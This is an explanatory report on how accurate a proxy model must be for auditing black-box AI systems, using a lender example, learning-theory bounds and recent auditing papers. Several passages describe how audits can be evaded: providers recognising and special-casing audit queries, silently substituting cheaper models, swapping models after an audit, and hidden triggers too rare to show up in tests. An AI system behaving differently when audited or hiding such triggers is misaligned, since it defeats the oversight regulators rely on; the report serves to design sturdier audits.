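# How good a proxy must be to audit a black-box model

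## What a proxy is and what it is for

An audit of an AI system assesses whether the system has some property that a law, an industry standard or a customer requires, such as equal treatment of two groups of people or a low rate of toxic output. Some auditors can read the system's code, training data and internal parameters. Many have only black-box access, which Cen and Alur define in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* as the ability to send the system inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs, "but nothing further". The hidden system is the target of the audit, and one input together with its output is a query.

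The running example is a lender whose model outputs yes or no for each loan application. Ten thousand people apply in a year, 1,000 from a minority group and 9,000 from the majority. A regulator wants to know whether the two groups have the same chance of a yes, and it can submit applications and read the answers. If it could submit all 10,000, it would only have to count the yeses in each group.

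An auditor usually cannot query a black-box model without limit, because queries cost money and their number may be capped. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes an API (an interface for querying a company's software over the internet) that returns one response per call and charges for every call. Cen and Alur think a cap can be appropriate, because an auditor with enough queries could reconstruct the whole model, which may be a trade secret.

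The provider can also see from the queries what the auditor is looking at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) points out that audits in regulatory settings are typically declared or easy to detect, and gives the example of Meta's Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Citing internal documents, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta staff had worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan, including regulators, used to search the library for scam ads (the article is reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Staff then reportedly ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. A Meta spokesman said this was not misleading, because the ads were removed from the company's platforms as well as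 from the library. A lender that recognised the regulator's applications could similarly treat them specially, although it would be using a predictive model rather than a searchable archive.

A proxy is whatever the auditor studies in place of the target. The auditor can often query it without limit, cheaply and without the provider seeing. But findings about the proxy apply to the target only to the extent that the two match.

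### Four kinds of proxy

The auditor can train a proxy on the target's own answers; many papers call the result a surrogate model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It could only call a function that returned their predictions. From those predictions, it wrote a formula for each model, with a median of 128 terms. On patients from a later period than the training data, the formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' predicted risks (measured by R² on the log-odds scale). A 42-term formula that the researchers fitted by a standard method reached 95.9%. The match was closest for logistic regressions and loosest for neural networks, at 94.1%.

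R² suits a target that returns a number. For a target that answers yes or no, the natural measure is the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs from a stated population on which the proxy and the target give different answers. The proxy's fidelity is one minus that rate.

An auditor may also use an existing model as a proxy. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and the logarithms of these probabilities help show how sure a model was of its output. Many closed systems do not disclose them. For closed AI agents of this kind, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) substitutes the log-probabilities of a small open model, such as Qwen3-32B. This assumes that one model's uncertainty carries information about another model's mistakes. The method does not guarantee this, so the assumption needs experimental support.

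Sometimes the proxy is a second source of data about the same system rather than a model. Suppose the lender gives the regulator a special interface for the audit. The regulator can put a few of the same applications through the public website, as an ordinary customer would, and compare the results. Godinot and colleagues include such check queries in their analysis. The auditor already has answers to them from the provider's public API, or from people paid to label them, so a mismatch exposes a falsified reply.

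Finally, the auditor may have a reference copy of the model. Many companies sell access to language models whose weights (the numbers that define the model) are public, and a dishonest company can bill for the advertised model while sending some requests to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own hardware and measures how unlikely each text from the provider is according to that copy. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges, plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Where the weights are not public, the auditor can use old answers as the reference instead. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text samples from one API at different times and tests statistically whether the same model wrote both.

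### Approximating an unknown function

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, has a standard way to ask how well a proxy can match a model that one can only query. An unknown function h\*, here the lender's model, gives a yes or a no for every possible input. The hypothesis class H is a set of candidate functions, such as the linear classifiers, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and give a yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The inputs come from a population D, here the year's applicants. The learner draws inputs at random from D, sees the outputs of h\* on them, and picks from H a hypothesis h that agrees with all of those outputs. The error of h is its disagreement rate with h\*, Pr(h(x) ≠ h\*(x)) for an input x drawn from D.

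A limited sample cannot generally guarantee that this error is zero. It may contain no example of some rare type of applicant on whom h is wrong, or it may by chance be unrepresentative altogether. Under the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. The tolerance ε allows for mistakes on rare cases the sample missed, and δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample leads to a larger error.

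A short argument shows how many queries this takes when H is finite and contains h\*. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. The chance that a given bad hypothesis agrees with h\* on m random inputs is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that even one of them survives all m queries is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

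m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ).

With a million candidate rules and ε = δ = 0.05, that comes to 337 queries. Multiplying the number of rules by a thousand adds only 138 more. The number of applicants does not enter the formula, so a lender with ten million applicants needs no more queries than one with 10,000.

All of this assumes that h\* is in H. If the regulator assumes a linear rule and the lender runs a neural network, there may be no hypothesis in H that agrees with every answer. Theorists call this agnostic learning. The best hypothesis in H then has some error OPT above zero, and the best possible guarantee is an error of at most OPT + ε. More queries reduce ε but not OPT. In the standard analysis, the number of queries needed also grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, because the learner can no longer rule out a hypothesis at its first mistake.

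An auditor, though, seldom cares about the predictions for their own sake. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, restated the problem accordingly. A regulator knows the hypothesis class, can query a company's hidden model h\*, and wants to estimate μ(h\*), a number that expresses some property of the model, to within ε. The property they chose is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions:

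μ(h) = Pr(h(x) = yes | minority) − Pr(h(x) = yes | majority).

If the lender approves 500 of the 1,000 minority applicants and 5,400 of the 9,000 majority applicants, the approval rates are 50% and 60%, a gap of ten percentage points to the minority's disadvantage. Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows the population and can easily compute μ for any candidate model, so the only difficulty is not knowing h\*. An auditor with a proxy can make a plug-in estimate by computing the gap on the proxy and reporting it as the target's. In this report, ε is the auditor's tolerance, the largest error in the estimated property that the auditor can accept.

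A proxy's error in the property can differ greatly from its error in the predictions. For example, a proxy could reverse the lender's decision on every minority applicant and copy it on everyone else. It would approve the 500 minority applicants whom the lender refused and refuse the 500 whom the lender approved. Its parity gap would be exactly right, even though it would disagree with the target on 10% of the population. An auditor can't rely on such luck, and a separate calculation is needed to find how large the error in the gap can be for a given disagreement rate.

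The same distinction makes the agnostic case, where the audited model may lie outside the auditor's model class, less demanding. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this case for an owner, such as a lender, who may replace the model after the audit. It defines the class's shortfall as the smallest difference in the audited property μ between the audited model and any model in the class. A class of crude rules can therefore have no shortfall even if none of them could predict who gets a loan.

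Some properties of a model cannot be determined by any proxy built only from the model's answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a property testable if two models that give the same answer to every input must also have the same value for that property. The parity gap of a fixed population is testable, but whether the lender meant to discriminate is not, because a careless developer and a malicious one could produce identical models.

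### Estimating, deciding and detecting

How good a proxy has to be depends on what the auditor wants from it. If the auditor wants a number, such as "ten points, give or take two", the proxy must have roughly the right approval rate in each group. Mistakes about individuals do no harm if they cancel out within each group.

Often the auditor instead needs to decide whether the gap is above the legal limit. Cen and Alur treat this as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the lender complies, and gives it up only on sufficient evidence. Two rates describe the test: how often the auditor condemns a compliant lender and how often the auditor catches one that breaks the rule. The auditor can also start by presuming that the lender breaks the rule, which gives the lender the incentive to supply evidence.

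How accurate a proxy must be to give the right verdict depends on the true gap, which the auditor does not know. If the limit is five points and the true gap is ten, an estimate that is off by four points still leads to the right verdict, but if the true gap is six, an error of two points can reverse it. Yadav and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a successful auditor. The auditor must answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ when the property's score is above ε, and no when the score is zero. For scores in between, they see no way to give a guarantee with a finite number of queries.

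Whether the limit applies to the difference between the rates or to their ratio also affects which lenders pass. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule" requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender above, with rates of 50% and 60%, passes at 83% despite its ten-point gap. A lender that approves 2% of one group and 3% of the other fails at 67%, with a gap of only one point. Yan and Zhang describe a small parity gap as a stronger version of the rule, but that is true only when the gap is no more than a fifth of the higher rate. A limit on the gap that suits the first lender would be too loose to be useful for the second. Someone must also set the limit beforehand, which Ajarra and Basu consider hard without knowing the social context and the application.

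The remaining job is detection, where the auditor asks whether the answers are genuine, or whether the system is still the one that an earlier audit examined. Detection requires more than a match on average. Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that, for every prompt, the API and the reference model give each possible response with the same probability. The proxy with the reversed minority decisions is perfect for estimating the gap but would be useless for detection, because it would contradict an honest lender on every minority application.

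Even a fairly good proxy can be too inaccurate to reveal cheating. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of disparity by changing two answers. A proxy with a 5% disagreement rate would produce about 20 mismatches in those 400 queries even without cheating, so the auditor couldn't tell the two false answers from ordinary proxy errors.

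A reference copy avoids most of that noise, but some remains even when the provider is honest. Language model providers choose their own settings for randomness and repetition, usually without documenting them, and these settings change the text. *API-TAIL* therefore sets its alarm threshold by running the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Across 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a provider used another model for a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of models and request settings. It never detected the swap in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings.

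## Working out how small the proxy's error must be

An auditor who reports the proxy's parity gap as the lender's needs to know how wrong that figure could be. The auditor can estimate the disagreement rate by sending some applications to both models and counting how often their answers differ. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, proved a bound on the error in the gap in terms of this rate.

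### From disagreement to the parity gap

Among the 1,000 minority applicants, the proxy's approval rate can differ from the lender's only if the two models disagree on some applicants. Each disagreement shifts the proxy's rate by one thousandth, so the two rates differ by at most d_min, the disagreement rate among minority applicants. Likewise, the two models' approval rates for majority applicants differ by at most d_maj, the disagreement rate in that group.

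The parity gap is one approval rate minus the other, so in the worst case the two errors add up:

|μ(proxy) − μ(target)| ≤ d_min + d_maj.

Often the auditor knows only the overall disagreement rate, d. If s is the smaller group's share of the population, then d = s·d_min + (1 − s)·d_maj. Because 1 − s is at least as large as s, d is at least s·(d_min + d_maj). Dividing by s gives the bound:

|μ(proxy) − μ(target)| ≤ d / s.

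For the lender, s is 10%, so the gap measured with a 95% fidelity proxy could be off by 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor needs d to be no more than 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. That is 99.8% fidelity, or at most 20 wrong answers among 10,000 applicants. The required fidelity would be 99% if the two groups were the same size, and 99.98% if the minority made up 1% of applicants.

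With a million candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the PAC formula gives 337 queries to bring the disagreement rate down to 5%. For 0.2%, it gives 8,406, which is close to the lender's total number of applicants.

The bound is a ceiling, though, and the real error can be anywhere below it. Suppose the proxy gets 500 of the 10,000 applicants wrong. The lender approves 50% of the minority and 60% of the majority, a gap of −10 points. What the proxy shows depends on who the 500 are and on the direction of the mistakes:

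| Where the 500 errors fall | Proxy's approval rates (minority, majority) | Proxy's gap, in points | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the minority, all wrong refusals | 0%, 60% | −60 | 50 |
| 5% of each group: wrong refusals in the minority, wrong approvals in the majority | 45%, 65% | −20 | 10 |
| All in the majority, all wrong refusals | 50%, 54.4% | −4.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% of each group, all wrong refusals | 45%, 55% | −10 | 0 |

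The estimation error in the first row equals the upper bound, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the proxy's errors. The last row has the same fidelity but no estimation error, which makes it a counterexample to Ajarra and colleagues' claim that estimating a property through a reconstructed model "always incurs higher error". They draw this claim from their own result, but it doesn't follow, because that result is an upper bound.

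The definition also uses the absolute value of the gap, so a proxy that favours the minority by ten points would count as a perfect match for a lender that disfavours it by ten. The derivation works just as well with the sign, and an auditor has good reason to keep it.

The same reasoning applies to other properties, with different divisors. For a rate over the whole population, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that a classifier labels toxic, the error is at most d because there is no group share to divide by. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, so the groups are smaller and the proxy needs higher fidelity. If 400 of the 1,000 minority applicants would repay, the relevant group is 4% of the population, and a tolerance of 0.02 requires 99.92% fidelity.

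Robustness is the share of inputs on which a small change flips the answer. The proxy and target can differ over whether an answer flips only if they disagree on the original input or the altered one, so the proxy's error in estimating robustness is at most the sum of the disagreement rates on original and altered inputs. An auditor needs to measure both rates because a proxy that matches the target well on real applications may match it badly on artificially altered ones.

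### Fidelity within each group

An auditor who can measure the groups separately should use the intermediate bound, d_min + d_maj. If the proxy disagrees with the model on 1% of each group, the error is at most two percentage points. For the lender's applicants, that allows 100 mistakes, five times as many as the auditor could accept knowing only the overall rate.

The direction of the proxy's errors matters too. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* that the error in the parity gap exactly equals the average signed error in one group minus the average signed error in the other, where signed error is the proxy's output minus the target's. In the table's last row, both averages are −5 points, so they cancel. In the second row, they are −5 and +5, so the parity gap is off by ten points.

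The study came out of research on explainable AI, where people train simple models, in effect proxies, to imitate complicated ones so that users can see roughly how a decision was made. The researchers used four datasets: incomes from the US census, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. On each they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as targets, leaving sex or race out of the inputs. They then imitated both targets in four ways. LIME and SHAP fit a simple model around one input at a time, while a generalised additive model (a sum of one curve per input variable) and a small decision tree imitate the target across all inputs.

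Fidelity differed between groups, sometimes by a lot. When LIME imitated the neural network on the census data, its agreement with the target differed by 20.6 percentage points between men and women. On the bar exam data, which distinguish five racial groups, the worst-served group was 21.4 points below average. With the additive model, the shortfall was 13.5 points. Logistic regressions were much easier to imitate, and their differences in agreement never exceeded 4.5 points in the main experiments. SHAP showed no differences when it could use every input variable, because it then reproduces the target's output by construction.

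The proxy fit the minority worst in only six of the 16 combinations of dataset, target and whole-model proxy, even though it sees fewer examples of that group. In seven, it fit the majority worst, and in the remaining three, a racial group that was neither the largest nor the smallest. Rebalancing the training data did not reliably reduce the differences between groups. For the decision trees, it failed to do so on most datasets, and in one case it increased them substantially.

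Equal fidelity across groups is a poor test of whether the proxy gets the gap between them right. For a decision tree imitating the logistic regression on the reoffending data, fidelity differed by only 0.1 points between the racial groups, but the average signed errors differed by 1.2 points. On the census data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between groups, but its average signed errors differed by only 0.8 points. (LIME's signed errors refer to predicted probabilities, so this is the error in the gap between average scores, before anyone turns the scores into yes or no.) To trust the gap, an auditor needs either low disagreement in both groups or a direct measurement of the signed errors.

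These were small models on tabular data, and the study is four years old. Later researchers have mostly studied why the differences arise. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data in which they could change one thing at a time. The differences in LIME's fidelity grew when the training data omitted part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the link between inputs and outcomes differed between groups, and when the target lacked a relevant variable. The effect was stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The first of these conditions matters to the lender's auditor because a proxy trained on minority applicants from one city, say, could be wrong about minority applicants elsewhere.

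*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests language models on pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he", and reports differences in how faithfully explanations reflect the model's decisions on the two versions. Many of these explanations score the importance of words without making predictions, so the parity bound doesn't apply to them directly. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), attributes part of the problem to the small number of minority examples in training data, which makes local approximations more variable. The 2022 experiments suggest that this can't be the only cause.

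A proxy's error can vary with distance from the point it was fitted around, as well as between demographic groups. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a neural network on artificial two-dimensional data, picked 50 points where it was almost undecided, and fitted a simple proxy around each. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen point. Compared with always predicting the neighbourhood's average, the proxy removed about 74% of the disagreement overall but only about 26% near the point.

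The overall figure is a weighted average of the regional ones, so a small region with a large error barely affects it. Burger's points correspond to borderline applicants. If a larger share of the minority is borderline, a proxy that does worse on borderline applicants would do worse on the minority, even if it treated similar applicants alike.

### Behaviour too rare to show up

A proxy that rarely disagrees with the target can still be badly wrong about things the target rarely does. Suppose a fault makes the lender's system refuse everyone who leaves a certain field blank, and ten of the 10,000 applicants do so. A proxy with 99.5% fidelity may be wrong about 50 people, who can easily include all ten. The bound for a plain rate still holds, so the proxy's estimate of how often the fault occurs is off by at most half a percentage point. But the true rate is only a tenth of a percentage point,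 so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to six times the true rate.

A proxy trained on the target's answers is unlikely to reproduce a fault unless those answers include an example of it. If the fault occurs on one in 1,000 inputs, m random queries all miss it with probability 0.999^m. Getting that probability below 5% takes about 3,000 queries, and below 1% about 4,600. Those queries are only enough to see the fault at least once, and estimating its rate to within a fifth of the true value, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 100 occurrences and so about 100,000 queries.

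Behaviour that is rare in the auditor's tests but common in use is an even harder case. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives two examples. Developers test a language model on prompts with almost no toxic language, but some users write mostly toxic prompts. Or they test a self-driving car on a few snowy roads, and the buyer lives where it snows all the time.

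Let r be the share of test inputs that trigger the behaviour and u the share of inputs that trigger it in use. Let L be the extra harm on such an input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now imagine two systems, one of them safe and the other identical except on the triggering inputs. The auditor draws m test inputs at random, and with probability (1 − r)^m none of them is a trigger. In that case the two systems give the same answers, and the auditor has no basis for giving them different estimates. Their average harm in use differs by u·L, so the estimate must be off by at least half of that for one of them. Srivastava's proof is looser by a factor of two. It shows that for the less favourable of the two systems, any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

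(u·L / 4) · (1 − r)^m.

In one example, one test prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, compared with 30% of prompts in use. The system does full harm on triggers and none on other prompts. After 1,000 random tests, the auditor has a 90% chance of having seen no harm, and the auditor's expected error is at least 6.8 percentage points. A proxy that agreed with the target on every prompt except the triggers would have 99.99% fidelity on the test population and 70% in use.

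How worrying this is depends on whether the auditor has to sample blindly. Srivastava's second result covers auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered over the inputs without any pattern, choosing queries this way doesn't improve the odds of hitting one. But such triggers are, on average, no more common in use than in tests, and the guaranteed error shrinks to about r·L/4, which is tiny when r is small. Snow and toxic language do have a pattern, and an auditor who thinks of snow can test in snow. The larger bound therefore matters mainly where nobody has thought of the relevant condition or someone has hidden it. Srivastava also points out that the constructions are worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

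Even very rare behaviour can matter in language models because they handle so many requests. A reply that occurs once in a million requests occurs a thousand times in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases from small tests. They estimate the probability that each test prompt draws out the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows regularly as the number of prompts increases, and they extrapolate this trend to up to 1,000 times as many queries as in the tests. The method works only if the trend continues, so it offers no protection against a trigger of Srivastava's kind.

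Other methods make the rare event more frequent, then correct the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines model steering with classical rare-event statistics to estimate how likely a given prompt is to produce harmful output. When steering requires access to the model's internals, a black-box auditor could steer only an open proxy, and would then estimate the proxy's rate of harmful output, not the audited model's.

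*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour in stages. It finds prompts that produce somewhat severe behaviour, searches similar prompts for more severe behaviour, and multiplies the conditional probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method estimated how often 12 models, including two frontier models, would consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied with the population of prompts. They also varied substantially between models, which makes it harder to infer a closed model's rate from an open model's.

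### Testing on the wrong population

Everything so far assumes that the auditor measures disagreement and computes the gap on the lender's actual applicants. Yan and Zhang's auditor knows that population, but a real auditor may have to use census data or another bank's applicants because the lender keeps its own records confidential.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even when the auditor queries the target itself, auditing on a population at total variation distance α from the real one can shift the parity gap by α. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to the same set of inputs. If 5% of the auditor's applicants are of a kind that never applies to the lender, and the rest match the lender's, α is 0.05 and the parity gap can shift by 0.05.

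The proof constructs an example with two groups of equal size. No applications in the real population carry a certain flag, but a share α of those in the auditor's population do. The model approves half of each group's unflagged applications. It approves all flagged applications from one group and none from the other. The real gap in approval rates is therefore zero, but the auditor finds a gap of α.

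The theorem shows that a shift of this size is possible, and a larger one can occur when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the auditor's population differs from the lender's only in that 500 minority applicants whom the lender would approve are replaced by 500 whom it would refuse. That is 5% of the population, so α is 0.05, but the minority's approval rate falls from 50% to zero and the gap shifts by 50 points. If the groups have the same sizes in both populations, the ceiling is α / s, for the same reason as before. The ceiling is α itself only for an average over everyone, which Srivastava gives as α·L for average harm.

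To measure the effect in practice, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then audited it for differences between men and women, using people from each of the other states in the dataset. The true gap in California was 0.01, but estimates from the other states' data were off by about 0.13 on average.

In another experiment the auditor had no data and made up applicants by drawing each attribute at random from its possible values. The estimate settled on a wrong value, and more queries didn't correct it. Testing a proxy on invented inputs carries the same risk, because high fidelity on those inputs doesn't guarantee high fidelity on real people.

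When an auditor has both an imperfect proxy and a population that differs from the real one, the total error is at most the proxy's error on the auditor's population plus the shift from using that population instead of the real one. Improving the proxy reduces only the first part.

### When a verdict survives the error

Ajarra and colleagues regard estimating a property as harder than checking whether it exceeds a threshold. The auditor doesn't know the true gap but can do the check using the proxy's gap. The verdict is correct if the error bound is smaller than the distance between the proxy's gap and the threshold.

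Suppose the legal limit is a gap of five points and the proxy shows ten. The lender is over the limit for certain if the error is below five points. With a 10% minority, that means an overall disagreement rate below 0.5%, or fewer than 50 wrong answers among the 10,000 applicants. If the auditor has measured the groups separately, it is enough for the two groups' disagreement rates to add up to less than 5%. If the proxy shows a gap of six points, only one point is left, and the overall rate must stay below 0.1%. (Any measured disagreement rate is itself an estimate from a sample, so the auditor should put its upper confidence limit into the calculation.)

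In the Californian audit, the largest acceptable gap was 0.2 and the true gap was 0.01, which left a margin of 0.19. An average error of 0.13 is terrible for an estimate, but most states' data still led to the right verdict. Data from six states (Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah) would have led the auditor to condemn a model that was almost exactly fair. An auditor who knew only the average error could not have foreseen this, because the rule needs a bound that holds for the case at hand.

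When the bound is larger than the margin, the verdict may be correct, but the audit is inconclusive. The auditor can try to settle it by measuring fidelity in each group, improving the proxy or querying the target directly. An inconclusive audit may be the usual outcome for rare behaviour. If a standard allows toxic replies to at most one prompt in 1,000, an auditor using a proxy with 99.5% fidelity can never show that the target complies, even if the proxy produces no toxic replies. The auditor can show that the target violates the standard, but only if the proxy's own rate is above six in 1,000.

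A limit on the ratio of the approval rates, like the four-fifths rule, needs its own calculation because an error in either rate changes the ratio. If the proxy shows approval rates of 50% and 60%, the lender passes, and that verdict is safe as long as the disagreement rate in each group is no more than about 1.1%, since (50 − 1.1) / (60 + 1.1) is still 80%. If the rates are 2% and 3%, the lender fails by a wider margin, but that verdict is safe only up to a disagreement rate of about 0.2% in each group, because at such low approval rates a few wrong answers change the ratio a lot.

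## Deciding whether to imitate the target or estimate the property directly

An auditor who only wants the parity gap does not need a proxy. The auditor can draw applicants at random from each group, submit them to the lender, and subtract one approval rate from the other. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so estimating the gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. Yan and Zhang use this method as a baseline for more sophisticated ones.

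To estimate the property directly for the lender, within two percentage points at 95% confidence, the auditor would submit all 1,000 minority applicants and about 1,800 of the 9,000 majority applicants. The PAC formula gave 8,406 random queries for a proxy that guarantees the same tolerance, though this is a worst-case figure and many proxies need fewer. An auditor who plans to query at random anyway still gets a firmer guarantee here by counting approvals.

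Random sampling also needs the same number of queries for a linear rule as for a neural network, and it works just as well for estimating a chatbot's rate of toxic replies. Imitation can beat random sampling only by choosing which queries to send.

### When choosing the queries pays off

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff. The auditor can sort the applicants by income and submit the one in the middle. A yes means the cutoff is lower and a no means it is higher, so either answer halves the range where the cutoff could be. If the auditor keeps submitting the middle applicant in the remaining range, that range contains less than 1% of the applicants after seven answers. Learning theorists call this active learning, because the learner chooses each query based on earlier answers.

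A linear model with d inputs takes roughly d such searches, or on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries. This holds when the model has no constant term and the population has a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. With d = 20 and ε = 0.01, random sampling needs about 10,000 queries and active learning about 92. Both figures leave out constant factors, but those are unlikely to close a hundredfold gap.

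| Tolerance ε | Random sampling, 1/ε² | Active learning with 20 inputs, 20·ln(1/ε) | Number of inputs at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 46 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 60 | 134 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 92 | 2,171 |

A small minority adds little to the number of queries active learning needs. If the minority makes up 10% of applicants, the proxy's overall disagreement rate has to be ten times lower, but the number of queries grows only logarithmically as that rate falls, so it rises from 92 to 138.

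The advantage disappears when the model has many inputs and the tolerance is loose, as the last column shows. For linear models and groups with normally distributed inputs, Yan and Zhang give an algorithm that needs about as many queries as the smaller of d and 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer.

The same paper also has a result for other classes of model, based on their VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is above 1/ε², where ε is the auditor's tolerance, there is some population on which random sampling is close to the best possible method. For a tolerance of 0.01, the threshold is 10,000. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above that, so an auditor has no general guarantee of doing better than random sampling.

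*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that some populations can remove the advantage even for a linear model with two inputs. If applicants form a circle on a plot of income against debt, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear model could refuse that person alone. The model's answers about the others don't reveal who was refused, so the auditor has to query the applicants one by one.

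The searches can also go wrong if the lender's model isn't linear, whereas random sampling is unaffected. They may also require artificial applicants. In Yan and Zhang's algorithm for normally distributed inputs, most queries set one input to a chosen value and all the others to zero, and a lender could easily recognise such applications.

### Tracking the range of the property

Yan and Zhang's main method uses the hypothesis class without trying to learn the model. It goes as follows:

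1. Start with a version space that contains every model in the class.
2. Find the largest and the smallest parity gap among the models in the version space.
3. If they differ by more than 2ε, submit another query, remove every model that would have answered differently, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and report the midpoint between the two.

The target is always consistent with its own answers, so it stays in the version space and its gap stays within the range. If the range is at most 2ε wide, its midpoint is within ε of the target's gap.

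This can happen long before the auditor knows the model. Suppose the lender uses an income cutoff, and the answers so far place it between $30,000 and $40,000. Suppose 8% of each group earns an income in that range, and those incomes are distributed the same way in both groups. Moving the cutoff within the range then changes both approval rates equally. All the remaining models therefore have the same gap, so the auditor can stop, even though two of them may disagree about up to 8% of the applicants. An auditor who wanted to imitate the lender would have to keep searching for the cutoff.

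The number of queries depends on how the auditor chooses them in step 3. Yan and Zhang treat the choice as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer that some remaining model could give. The cost of a version space V is the number of queries still to come when both sides play perfectly:

Cost(V) = 0 if the range of gaps in V is at most 2ε; otherwise
Cost(V) = 1 + min over inputs x of max over answers y of Cost(models in V that answer y on x).

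An auditor who always picks the minimising input needs at most Cost(H) queries for the whole class H, and no deterministic method can guarantee the tolerance with fewer. Up to a constant factor, Cost(H) is at most ln|H| times the number of queries random sampling needs. For a million candidate rules, ln|H| is about 14. Cost(H) is also within a known bound for a standard active learning algorithm.

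The best query is hard to compute because the auditor has to work through the possible continuations of the game, and their number grows very quickly. Yan and Zhang prove that even approximating Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3·ln|H| is intractable under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their proof links the problem to finding the shallowest decision tree that distinguishes a set of objects, which was already known to be hard to approximate.

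They therefore offer a randomised method that a computer can run if it has good tools for fitting models in the class. A learning algorithm first guesses a model. The auditor then looks for a small set of inputs such that all models that agree with the guess on those inputs have gaps within 2ε of one another. If the lender's answers match the guess on all of these inputs, the audit ends. If not, the learning algorithm gets the mistake as a new example and guesses again. With a million candidate rules, a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates. The total number of queries exceeds Cost(H) by only logarithmic factors.

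Both methods work for any property that depends only on the inputs and the model's answers. Equal opportunity also depends on who would repay, and Yan and Zhang leave such properties as an open problem. A more basic difficulty with language models is that an auditor has no manageable list of candidate models to eliminate.

### Estimates that survive a change of model

After an audit, a company can change its model without leaving the auditor any evidence, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within ε of the gap of every model in the class that fits those answers. Their stopping rule ensures this because the audit ends only when all the models that fit have similar gaps.

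Random sampling does not prevent a company from changing the audited property later while keeping its answers to the auditor the same. Suppose a minority group has 200 people, and the model class contains a model for every possible set of decisions about them. All the models treat the majority alike. The auditor submits 100 minority applicants at random, sees 50 approvals and estimates the approval rate at 50%, which is probably close to the truth on the day of the audit. Afterwards, the company can refuse or approve all of the other 100, so the rate could be anywhere between 25% and 75% without contradicting any of its answers.

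Protecting against this can take many more queries. In another of Yan and Zhang's examples, random sampling estimates the gap to within 25 points with the same number of queries whatever the group's size, while a manipulation-proof estimate needs a number proportional to that size. If the model class can fit any data, the lender's auditor would have to query 9,640 of the 10,000 applicants to get a manipulation-proof estimate with a tolerance of two points.

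The same example shows why randomness helps. A deterministic auditor who sees only refusals submits a predictable series of applicants. A company could refuse everyone in that series and approve everyone else, and the auditor couldn't distinguish it from a company that refuses everybody.

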